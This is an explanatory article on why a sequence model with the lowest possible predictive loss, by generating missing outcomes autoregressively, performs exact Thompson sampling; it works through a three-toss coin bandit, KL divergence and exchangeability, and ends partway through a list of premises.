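# When a sequence model with the lowest possible predictive loss samples exactly from the posterior

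## Thompson sampling, sequence models and predictive loss

Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. An agent can do this exactly with a model that only predicts outcomes, provided that the model has the lowest possible predictive loss and that further conditions hold on the training data and on how the agent uses the model.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, proved that a sequence model samples exactly from the posterior if it samples from the true conditional distributions. This needs explaining because the model holds neither a prior nor a posterior, while Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method. In its usual form, the agent starts with a prior over some hidden quantity, updates it to a posterior as data come in, and draws samples from that posterior.

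### Bandit problems

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the result of the action it picked. The actions are called arms, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website with several banner ads. Each visitor sees one ad and clicks or doesn't, and the site never learns what that visitor would have done with a different ad. Showing the ad with the best record gets clicks now, while showing a little-tried ad may reveal a better one to use later.

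In this example, an agent makes T = 3 choices between two arms, where T is the horizon. Arm A pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its success rate θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then stays fixed, and the agent does not know it. Arm B always pays 0.5, which the agent knows.

The rate θ is a latent parameter, an unobserved quantity that governs the outcomes. The task distribution generates whole decision problems. Here each new problem has the same arm B and a new coin with a newly drawn rate. In the news-recommendation setting of Cai and colleagues, a problem is a set of new articles, and the task distribution describes how headlines and reader responses vary together. An agent may also have prior information about the current problem, such as the text of those headlines.

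The task distribution is the prior. For a coin with a uniform prior, every value of θ is equally plausible before any toss. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, whose mean after s successes in n tosses is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For example, one success in one toss gives a posterior density of 2θ, which favours higher values of θ, and a posterior mean of 2/3.

Cai and colleagues describe the same problem without θ. They use a table of what every arm would yield at every time step. The agent sees one entry per step. An agent that could see the whole table would know which arm yields the most over the horizon and would have no reason to explore, so the agent's uncertainty comes entirely from the entries it has not seen.

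The two descriptions can disagree about which arm is best. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) defines the best arm as the one with the highest expected reward, which for arm A is θ. Cai and colleagues define it as the arm whose row in the table has the highest average. Suppose θ is 0.6 and arm A's three tosses would come out 1, 0, 0. Arm A then has a higher expected reward than arm B (0.6 to 0.5) but a lower row average (1/3 to 1/2). Over a thousand steps, A's row average would be close to θ and the distinction would hardly matter, but with three steps it matters a lot. From here on, "best" means having the highest row average unless stated otherwise.

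Bayesian regret measures how well an agent does. It is the reward lost against the best fixed action, averaged over the task distribution and over any randomness in the agent's own choices:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t^{(a)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t^{(A_t)}\right]$$

Here $R_t^{(a)}$ is the reward arm a would give at step t, and $A_t$ is the arm the agent picks. Cai and colleagues divide by T to get a loss per step. An agent that plays A three times on the row 1, 0, 0 gets a total reward of 1, while B would have given 1.5, so it loses 0.5 on that problem. Because Bayesian regret is an average, it can be low even for a method that does badly on some coins, if those coins are rare.

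### Thompson sampling

Thompson (1933) proposed the method in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, before such problems were called bandits. Writing about research planning, he saw no objection to "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action cannot wait for more data. Thompson (1935) restated the proposal in *On the Theory of Apportionment*. He suggested giving treatment 1 to a fraction P of individuals, where P is the probability, given the results so far, that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2. The more obvious policy is to treat the two alike until the evidence passes some threshold and then drop one.

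He argued from a symmetry between two risks. If treatment 1 goes to a fraction f, the risk of assigning it when it is worse is (1 − P)f, and the corresponding risk for treatment 2 is P(1 − f). The two risks are equal exactly when f = P.

Russo and Van Roy state the general rule for any number of actions. With $H_{t-1}$ for the history before step t and $A^*$ for the best action,

$$\mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid H_{t-1}) = \mathbb{P}(A^* = a \mid H_{t-1}) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

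Cai and colleagues define Thompson sampling as probability matching, which means choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. The usual method is to draw one value of the latent parameter from the posterior and take the action that would be best if that value were true. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, note that when the latent parameter determines which action is best, this is equivalent to drawing the action directly from the posterior over best actions. Given the data, the sampled parameter has the same distribution as the true one, so the best action under the sample has the same distribution as the true best action.

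Russo, Van Roy and colleagues illustrate Thompson sampling with three arms that have uniform priors. The first arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the highest estimated mean, plays the first arm and will probably keep playing it indefinitely. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It avoids the second arm because that arm is almost certainly worse than the first, but it tries the third fairly often because five observations leave plenty of room for that arm to be the best. An agent that explores by occasionally picking an arm uniformly at random would explore the second arm as often as the third.

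The agent samples a plausible success rate for each arm from the posterior and compares these rates. The same tutorial warns that people commonly confuse this with sampling a plausible next payoff.

The definition doesn't require the agent to calculate P. Thompson used a cardboard box and ball bearings instead. He started with one plain ball for treatment 1 and one dulled ball for treatment 2, and after each trial he added a ball of the kind that matched the treatment just tried. To choose the next treatment, he shuffled the balls into a random line. He chose treatment 1 if r + 1 plain balls came up before r′ + 1 dulled ones, where r and r′ are the numbers of failures so far under treatments 1 and 2. He had proved that this happens with probability exactly P. In four runs of 40 trials each, with treatment 1 set to fail always and treatment 2 to fail about half the time, this procedure assigned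 treatment 1 only 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

An exact Thompson sampler for two treatments existed in 1935. It used a physical process whose results had the right frequencies, and it contained no posterior. The claim about sequence models is of the same kind, with a trained model in place of the physical process.

### What more data would remove, and what it would not

An agent about to toss arm A has epistemic uncertainty about θ, which more tosses would reduce. It also has aleatoric uncertainty about how this particular toss will land, which would remain even if it knew θ exactly. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a coin to make the same distinction. Only epistemic uncertainty gives the agent a reason to explore, because exploring can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

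*On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) points out that a predictive distribution combines the variability of the future observation with uncertainty about the parameter. After one success, the chance that A succeeds again is 2/3. The chance would be the same for a coin with a known success rate of 2/3, even though there would be nothing left to learn about that coin's rate.

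Cai and colleagues give a starker example with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody has seen which. For both, the predicted probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. After one toss, it is still 1/2 for the fair coin, while the other coin has become completely predictable. The coins differ in the joint distribution of the whole sequence, which determines how the prediction for later tosses changes with the results of earlier ones. A model that only predicts outcomes might therefore contain the information Thompson sampling needs, even though its next prediction alone does not. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, trace the idea to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who viewed uncertainty as coming from data not yet observed rather than from latent parameters.

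### Sequence models and their loss

A sequence model gives the probability of the next outcome, given the outcomes so far and any prior information. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T) = p(y_1)\, p(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Large language models have this form, with pieces of text as the outcomes, while here the outcomes are an arm's payoffs. (Models that predict the best action directly need a separate treatment. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that code-writing language models approximately do this.) For arm A, the rule "after s successes in n tosses, give the next success a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2)" is a perfect sequence model. The formula is the posterior mean from before, but a program can apply it by storing two counts, without using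 θ.

The predictive loss of a model $\hat p$ is the expected sum, over a whole sequence, of minus the log of the probability it gave to each outcome:

$$\ell(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \hat p(Y_t \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})\right].$$

The expectation is over sequences from the task distribution, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If there is prior information, every probability is also conditional on it. Over three tosses of arm A, a model that always gives 1/2 has a loss of 3 log 2, or about 2.079 nats. The rule (s + 1)/(n + 2) has a loss of about 1.936 nats, the lowest any model can reach on this coin. A model that attains the lowest possible loss is an exact minimiser. A model's excess loss is its loss minus that minimum, which is about 0.144 nats for the model that always gives 1/2. This is the total over three predictions, so the average per prediction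 is a third of that.

Excess loss is also a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a distribution p to a distribution q is the expected log ratio of their probabilities when the outcomes come from p:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right].$$

Cai and colleagues use the identity that a model's excess loss equals the KL divergence from the true distribution of whole sequences to the model's. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. In the coin example, the true distribution gives probability 1/4 each to three successes in a row and three failures in a row, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. The model that always predicts 1/2 gives each of the eight sequences probability 1/8. The divergence is 0.144 nats, the same as the excess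 loss.

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how such systems work, notes that training typically minimises the loss only approximately. A model with the lowest possible predictive loss is therefore an idealisation.

A sequence model can also generate outcomes autoregressively. It samples an outcome, adds it to the record as if it had really happened, and samples the next outcome given the longer record, repeating until the sequence is complete. For a coin with no recorded flips, the rule above gives the first draw a 1/2 probability of success. The probability of another success is 2/3 after one sampled success and 3/4 after two. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that a model predicts from prefixes of real data during training but from its own earlier samples during generation.

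A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes does not change their joint distribution. The tosses of arm A are exchangeable because each order of two successes and one failure has probability 1/12. They are not independent, since a success on the first toss raises the chance of success on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. Clicks on an ad that people get tired of are not exchangeable, because early successes followed by late failures are more likely than the reverse. Cai and colleagues interpret exchangeability as stability over time, which lets the agent learn about an arm's later outcomes from its early ones.

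### The coin after one success

Suppose now that the agent has tried A once and that it succeeded. Two choices remain, and the outcome table looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm A | 1 | ? | ? |
| Arm B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A greedy agent would take A, because 2/3 is more than 0.5. Thompson sampling takes A with the posterior probability that A is the best arm over all three steps, including the success already in the table. How often should it now choose A, and can an agent get that frequency right using only the rule (s + 1)/(n + 2)?

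## What the exact minimiser of predictive loss has learned

The rule (s + 1)/(n + 2) came from Bayes' rule and a uniform prior. Training a model on recorded tosses uses neither. It only reduces a loss, but if the loss reaches its lowest possible value, the model's predictions must equal (s + 1)/(n + 2). The proof uses only the chain rule of probability and one inequality about logarithms.

### From excess loss to the true distribution

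Let p be the true distribution of outcome sequences and $\hat p$ the model's. The excess loss is a difference between two expectations over the same sequences, so they combine into one:

$$\ell(\hat p) - \ell(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(Y_t \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})}{\hat p(Y_t \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})}\right].$$

A sum of logs is the log of a product, and the conditional probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so the excess loss is

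$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Y_1, \dots, Y_T)}{\hat p(Y_1, \dots, Y_T)}\right] = D(p \,\|\, \hat p).$$

Cai and colleagues state this as Lemma 9 and call it a standard result. With prior information, the excess loss is the divergence averaged over that information. The derivation does not require exchangeable outcomes or a latent parameter.

For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio of the two probabilities gives

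$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\hat p(Y)}{p(Y)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\hat p(Y)}{p(Y)}\right] = 1 - \sum_{y:\, p(y) > 0} \hat p(y) \ge 0.$$

The divergence is never negative, so ℓ(p) is the lowest loss any model can reach. The divergence is zero only if the ratio is 1 for every sequence that can occur. An exact minimiser therefore gives every complete sequence its true probability.

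The step-by-step predictions follow from the probabilities of whole sequences. The probability of a partial history is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it, and the prediction after that history is a ratio of two such sums. If the sums are right, so is the ratio, as long as the history has positive probability. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for networks trained on many tasks: the excess loss is zero only if the network's distribution equals the true mixture over tasks.

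The divergence can also be split up by position in the sequence:

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p(\cdot \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1}) \,\|\, \hat p(\cdot \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})\big)\right].$$

Every term is at least zero, so a model can't make up for a bad prediction at one step with a very good one at another. The terms for the model that always predicts 1/2 on the three-toss coin are as follows.

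| History | Probability of the history | True chance of success next | Divergence of the prediction 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tosses | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One success | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.057 |
| One failure | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.057 |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.131 |
| One of each, in either order | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two failures | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.131 |

Weighting each divergence by the probability of its history gives 0.057 nats for the second toss and 0.087 for the third, which add up to the excess loss of 0.144. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes the same kind of position-by-position comparison for transformers. For data sources with a fully specified prior, it computes the exact Bayesian prediction after each observed token and checks whether this predicts the transformer's loss.

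### The coin's exact minimiser

The (s + 1)/(n + 2) rule follows from the true distribution of sequences. A particular sequence with s successes in n tosses has probability

$$\int_0^1 \theta^s (1 - \theta)^{n - s}\, d\theta = \frac{s!\,(n - s)!}{(n + 1)!}.$$

Adding one more success replaces s with s + 1 and n with n + 1. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the posterior predictive distribution, the prediction an agent gets by averaging over θ, weighted by the posterior. Genewein and colleagues call it the Laplace predictor.

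A model can learn this without seeing θ because of how the training sequences are generated. Suppose each sequence comes from a new coin with its own rate. A coin with a rate of 0.9 is nine times as likely as one with a rate of 0.1 to produce a sequence that starts with a success. Among the sequences that start with a success, the coins' rates therefore follow the posterior density 2θ, and 2/3 of these sequences continue with another success. The model only has to match these frequencies. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

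The lowest possible average loss is 1.936 nats for the three tosses. The loss is log 4 nats when all three agree, which happens half the time, and log 12 nats otherwise. A predictor given θ would have an average loss of only 1.5 nats, because it wouldn't have to infer θ from the early tosses. So "lowest possible" means lowest among models that are given only the outcomes and any prior information.

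Training on a different population of coins has the same effect as choosing a different prior, so it changes the exact minimiser. The uniform prior belongs to the Beta family, which has parameters α and β. Cai and colleagues give the general predictor for this family, which is (α + s)/(α + β + n) after s successes in n trials. For arms that rarely succeed, the task distribution might have α = 1 and β = 9. The exact minimiser would then start at 1/10 and rise only to 2/11 after a success, whereas the minimiser for the uniform prior rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

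### What "exactly minimises" requires

The loss in the proof is an expectation over the whole task distribution, but training reduces the average loss on a finite set of sequences. The empirical next-token distribution has the lowest training loss. After each history, it assigns each outcome a probability equal to the fraction of times that outcome followed the history in the training set. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses this distribution to trace a language model's behaviour back to its data.

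Suppose the training set has only three sequences: three successes, three failures, and success–failure–success. The empirical distribution gives each probability 1/3, so its training loss is log 3, or 1.099 nats per sequence. The correct rule has a higher training loss, 1.752 nats. But no training sequence starts with a failure followed by a success, so the empirical distribution gives that pattern zero probability. One new coin in six produces it, so the empirical distribution's expected loss on new coins is infinite.

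More data solves this problem for three tosses, because there are only eight possible sequences, but long sequences are too numerous to learn by counting alone. Cai and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 500 binary outcomes, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of length 500. A model trained on sequences that long has to generalise from the histories it has seen to similar ones.

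The model class must also contain the true distribution, a condition that Genewein and colleagues call realizability. Suppose a model can remember only the previous toss. Its lowest possible loss is 1.966 nats, which it reaches by predicting success with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Even if training reaches this minimum, the excess loss is 0.031 nats. The model still predicts 2/3 after two successes, when the right answer is 3/4, and after a failure and then a success, when the right answer is 1/2.

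A mismatch can be less obvious than a short memory. In a synthetic experiment by Cai and colleagues, arms' success rates came from a mixture of two Beta distributions, but some models could express only a single Beta. Even with fitted parameters, those models' intervals for an arm's average reward contained the true average substantially less reliably.

The loss has to include every position in the sequence. A model that follows the (s + 1)/(n + 2) rule for two tosses and predicts 1/2 from then on is an exact minimiser for two-toss sequences, but has an excess loss of 0.087 nats on three-toss sequences. If the loss included only the last outcome, a model could predict the third toss as well as possible from two real ones and still start every generated sequence with a success. The weights on the positions don't change the exact minimiser as long as they are all positive, because the true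 distribution minimises each term separately.

Ortega and colleagues warn that a network's accuracy on sequences longer than those it was trained on depends on how well it generalises. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of networks trained on 20-step episodes that still did well at 30 steps. But having the lowest possible loss over 20 steps doesn't guarantee that a network will do well at 30.

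A loss for probabilistic forecasts is proper if reporting the true distribution minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other report does (*Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules*, 2021). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review these losses and give several strictly proper examples, including the log loss and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a predicted probability and a 0-or-1 outcome. The identity with the KL divergence holds only for the log loss, but any strictly proper loss that covers every position has the same exact minimiser.

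Squared error identifies only the mean of the next outcome, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes. If q is the prediction and m is the true mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - q)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (m - q)^2,$$

which is lowest at q = m whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For binary outcomes this is enough, because the mean is the probability of success and determines everything else. In general it isn't enough. Compare arm B, which always pays 0.5, with a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. The best squared-error prediction is 0.5 for both arms after every possible history. Over three steps, though, arm B's average is certain to be 0.5, while the fair coin's average can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An agent with only the predicted means couldn't generate realistic outcomes for both.

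Absolute error fails even for binary outcomes, because the median minimises it. After one success on arm A, a model trained to minimise it would predict another success with certainty, although the true chance is 2/3.

Finally, even an exact minimiser can predict anything after a history of probability zero. The uniform coin has no such histories, since every finite sequence of tosses can occur, but the earlier coin that always lands on the same, unknown side can't produce a success followed by a failure. The loss therefore doesn't determine what the model predicts after that sequence. An agent that works only on tasks from the task distribution never meets it. The model also never generates it, because an exact minimiser gives impossible continuations zero probability. These undetermined predictions come up when someone uses the model on a different kind of coin.

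Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with uniformly distributed rates and then looked for a short prefix that would make a network predict well for a coin with a rate of 0.2. Six ordinary tosses can't do this perfectly, because the Laplace predictor gives 1/8 after zero successes and 1/4 after one, and its prediction keeps shifting as more tosses come in. The researchers also tried prefixes made of arbitrary vectors that don't correspond to any toss. Six tuned vectors worked better than the best six tosses, and such prefixes could even make untrained networks predict well. The Bayesian account doesn't cover these inputs, because they never appear in the data that define the loss.

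### When a latent parameter exists

So far the coin has had a success rate because the example gave it one. De Finetti's theorem describes when a sequence of outcomes must behave as if it had a rate. Suppose that an infinite sequence of successes and failures is exchangeable. Then there is exactly one distribution Π over rates between 0 and 1 such that, for every n and every particular sequence with s successes,

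$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1 - \theta)^{n - s}\, d\Pi(\theta).$$

The sequence behaves as if someone had drawn θ from Π and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that rate. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that the theorem accounts for long-run frequencies, with the share of successes converging to θ. According to *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), de Finetti proved the theorem in 1929 for outcomes of 0 and 1. The general version replaces θ with an unknown distribution over outcomes. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) concludes that, under the usual axioms of probability, coherent prediction of an exchangeable sequence is equivalent to Bayesian updating on that unknown distribution.

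The theorem does not always hold for finite sequences. Suppose a box holds one winning and one losing ticket, and an agent draws both in random order. Win–lose and lose–win each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. If there were a latent win rate θ, the probability of two wins would be the average of θ². Since two wins are impossible, θ would have to be 0, but then two losses would be certain, which is also impossible. Although there is no latent rate, an exact minimiser still exists. It gives a win probability 1/2 on the first draw and predicts the opposite of the first result on the second, for a total loss of log 2.

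Even when a rate θ exists, a finite horizon may not determine its distribution. With three tosses, the sequence probabilities depend on the prior only through the averages of θ, θ² and θ³. For the uniform prior, these are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They are the same for a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a rate of about 0.211 and the other about 0.789 (exactly, 1/2 ± 1/(2√3)). All eight sequences therefore have the same probabilities under both task distributions, so the exact minimiser is also the same.

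The two priors can still give different answers to a question about θ. After one success, the probability that θ is above 1/2 is 0.75 under the uniform prior and 0.789 under the bag. They give the same answer to any question about the three tosses, because the joint distribution of the tosses is the same. Their predictions first differ on a fourth toss. After three successes, the chance of another is 4/5 under the uniform prior and 7/9 under the bag. It therefore helps to define the best arm by its row in the outcome table, because the exact minimiser over T steps determines everything about that row but not necessarily the posterior over θ.

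A trained model needn't have a latent parameter of its own either. Any rule for predicting the next outcome defines a single distribution over whole sequences, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains, but that distribution is exchangeable only under further conditions. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem therefore covers a transformer only if its predictions define an exchangeable distribution. The model that uses only the last toss fails this requirement. It gives success–success–failure a probability of 1/9 and success–failure–success a probability of 1/18, so its predictions can't come from a coin with a latent bias.

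An exact minimiser on exchangeable data has the same distribution over sequences as the data, so reordering the history can't change its next prediction. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses this invariance as a test and concludes that current language models aren't exact posterior predictors, because reordering the examples in a prompt can change their predictions. It adds that their total loss can still stay close to a Bayesian predictor's.

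### Behaviour and internal states

The proof depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on anything inside the model. For example, three different programs could predict the three-toss coin. The first stores the numbers of successes and failures and applies the rule. The second uses a table with one entry for each of the seven possible histories. The third keeps a posterior density over θ and computes its mean. All three generate the same sequences with the same probabilities and have a loss of 1.936 nats, so a designer could not tell from the loss which program they had.

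Ortega and colleagues describe trained systems as behaving "as if" they had a probabilistic model. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) similarly treats Bayes-optimal behaviour as the implicit solution of an optimisation problem, with no explicit modelling assumption. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues argue on information-theoretic grounds that training on next-token prediction makes models of any architecture adapt to their context.

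Training still has to produce some internal mechanism, which could be very simple for the coin. To predict perfectly, a network's memory must distinguish histories that require different predictions, now or later. The counts of successes and failures are enough for this. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on coin sequences of length ten. When they plotted its memory states, the layout looked much like the grid of possible counts. They also noted that the loss does not force a network to use the smallest possible set of states.

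Mikulik and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers then trained a second network to translate between the internal states of the trained networks and those of the Bayes-optimal agents. Translating the trained networks' states into the optimal agents' states worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable. The researchers suspect that the trained networks keep more information than they need. For instance, heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts, but a network may store them as two different states. Both states lead to the same prediction, but the counts aren't enough to tell which one the network is in.

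In the bandit tasks, translation into the Bayes-optimal states worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that almost every history leaves a distinct trace in a large random network's memory, and that a translator can work out the counts from this trace. Recovering the counts from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put them there.

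## Generating the missing outcomes gives exact Thompson sampling

After one success on arm A, two steps remain, and A's outcomes on both are unknown. Given those two entries of the outcome table, the agent could identify the best arm by comparing A's average with B's 0.5, without needing θ. A model that exactly minimises predictive loss can generate the two entries with the right probabilities, which is enough for exact Thompson sampling even though the model can't reveal their actual values.

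### Uncertainty about a table

Cai and colleagues write τ for the outcome table and Z for any prior information. A known function turns each outcome into a reward between 0 and 1. Arm a's average reward is a function of the table,

$$\mu_a(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t^{(a)},$$

and so is the best arm A*(τ). If two arms tie, a fixed rule decides between them.

On the usual Bayesian account, a news site that has just published an article doesn't know the article's true click rate, and each reader's response narrows it down. For Cai and colleagues, the site doesn't know how the remaining readers would respond, and each response fills in one missing outcome. They credit this view to the statistician Donald Rubin's work on missing data.

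This account suits a sequence model because the model predicts the table's entries. The table is also finite, so filling in a row of T entries takes at most T draws, whereas determining a latent rate exactly by generating tosses would take infinitely many.

Cai and colleagues call a generated table $\hat\tau_t$ an exact posterior sample at step t if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat\tau_t \in \cdot \mid H_{t-1}) = \mathbb{P}(\tau \in \cdot \mid H_{t-1}),$$

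where the history $H_{t-1}$ includes the prior information. "Exact" refers to how often each possible table comes up. A single generated table agrees with every outcome the agent has seen, but its other entries may well be wrong. Anything the agent calculates from the table also has the right posterior distribution, including the row averages and the best arm.

### The algorithm

At each step, the agent copies the outcomes it has observed into an empty table. It fills in the missing entries one at a time, sampling each value given all the entries already in the table. Then it takes the arm with the highest average in the completed table, observes one real outcome, and adds that outcome to its history. It discards the sampled values before the next step.

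Cai and colleagues call this Thompson sampling via autoregressive generation. The agent learns only by adding one real outcome per step to the sequence model's input, and it never updates a posterior. Other exploration methods that normally sample from a posterior can also use the same generated tables.

The missing entries include outcomes from past steps. If the agent played B at step 1, it never learns what outcome A would have given then, but that entry still counts towards A's average, so the agent has to generate it. At step t, a table with |A| arms has |A|T − (t − 1) missing entries. With 10 arms and 500 steps, the agent generates about 2.4 million outcomes over the whole problem. Cai and colleagues expect repeated generation to take a lot of computation.

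### The coin again

After one success, the rule (s + 1)/(n + 2) gives A's second toss a 2/3 chance of success. If the agent generates a success there, the rule gives the third toss a chance of 3/4. If it generates a failure, the chance is 1/2. There are four possible completions:

| Generated tosses 2 and 3 | Probability | A's average | Best arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, success | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 | 1 | A |
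| Success, failure | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 2/3 | A |
| Failure, success | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 2/3 | A |
| Failure, failure | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/3 | B |

Arm B's row is 0.5 throughout, so the agent chooses A with probability 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. It doesn't have to calculate this number, because it generates one completion and acts on it, and 5/6 of completions favour A. The chance that the generated pair matches the real one is only 1/3.

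The same procedure gives the other choice probabilities. Before any tosses, A's total is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the agent plays A half the time. If it plays B first, it learns nothing and still plays A with probability 1/2. After A has failed once, A can beat B only by succeeding twice in a row, so the agent plays A with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The agent always plays A after two successes, because A is then certain to be the best arm, and never after two failures, because A can't be.

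An agent that sampled θ from the posterior instead would play A with probability 3/4, the chance that θ is above 1/2. Both agents are exact Thompson samplers, but they define the best arm differently. For any odd horizon T, the generating agent plays A after a first success with probability (3T + 1)/(4T), which is 5/6 for three steps and 0.752 for 101. With the previous section's bag of two kinds of coin, the probability would change for the agent that samples θ, but the generating agent's probability for three steps would still be 5/6.

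Cai and colleagues bound how much the choice of definition can matter when outcomes are independent given the latent parameters. Always playing the arm with the highest latent mean gives an average reward per step at most $2\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|/T}$ lower than always playing the arm with the highest row average. For two arms, the bound is about 0.074 at a thousand steps. At three steps it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative.

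### Why the generated table is an exact posterior sample

Lemma 3 of Cai and colleagues states that the completed table is an exact posterior sample if the agent samples every entry from its true conditional distribution. They omit the proof because it is just the chain rule of probability. Let o be the observed entries and $m_1, \dots, m_k$ the values that the agent generates, in order. The probability of generating those values is

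$$p(m_1 \mid o)\, p(m_2 \mid o, m_1) \cdots p(m_k \mid o, m_1, \dots, m_{k-1}) = p(m_1, \dots, m_k \mid o).$$

The right-hand side is the true joint probability of the missing entries, given the observed ones. The agent can generate the missing entries in any order. For instance, the probability of a failure on toss 2 and a success on toss 3 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 if the agent generates toss 2 first, and 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 if it generates toss 3 first.

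We still need to connect this formula to the definition, which conditions on the history. The history also records which arms the agent chose, and those choices could be informative too. Suppose an operator knew how A's next toss would land and made the agent play A only when it would succeed. Then the agent not playing A would be evidence of a failure.

This can't happen if the agent chooses using only its history and random numbers that are independent of the table. Suppose for simplicity that the outcomes are discrete. For any table τ that agrees with the history, Bayes' rule gives

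$$\mathbb{P}(\tau \mid H_{t-1}) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\tau \mid Z) \prod_{s<t} \mathbb{P}(A_s \mid H_{s-1})}{\sum_{\tau'} \mathbb{P}(\tau' \mid Z) \prod_{s<t} \mathbb{P}(A_s \mid H_{s-1})} = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\tau \mid Z)}{\sum_{\tau'} \mathbb{P}(\tau' \mid Z)},$$

where τ′ runs over all the tables that agree with the history. The choice probabilities are the same for all of these tables, so they cancel. What remains is the distribution of the table given the prior information and the observed entries, which is what the agent samples from. It therefore doesn't matter whether the agent first played A at random, out of greed or because of an earlier generated table. One success on A leads to the same posterior in each case.

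Lemma 4 is that the algorithm satisfies the definition of Thompson sampling, and its proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid H_{t-1}) = \mathbb{P}(A^*(\hat\tau_t) = a \mid H_{t-1}) = \mathbb{P}(A^*(\tau) = a \mid H_{t-1}).$$

The first equality holds because the agent takes the best arm in the generated table, and the second because that table is an exact posterior sample.

### The corollary and its premises

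Lemmas 3 and 4 assume that the agent can sample from the true conditional distributions. The previous section showed that an exact minimiser's predictions are those conditional distributions. Together, these results give a corollary about an agent that has only a trained model. The version here is for a model that predicts one arm's outcomes from left to right, the kind that Cai and colleagues train. Its premises are:

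1. The model has the lowest possible predictive loss on whole sequences of T outcomes, with every position included in the loss.
2. The sequences that define the loss, and any prior information that comes with them, have the same distribution as those of the arms the agent will face.
3. Each arm's outcomes are exchangeable, given its prior information.
4. The arms are independent of one another, so one arm's outcomes and prior information tell the agent nothing about another arm.
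5. The agent's choices depend only on its history and on independent random numbers, and they don't change the outcome table.
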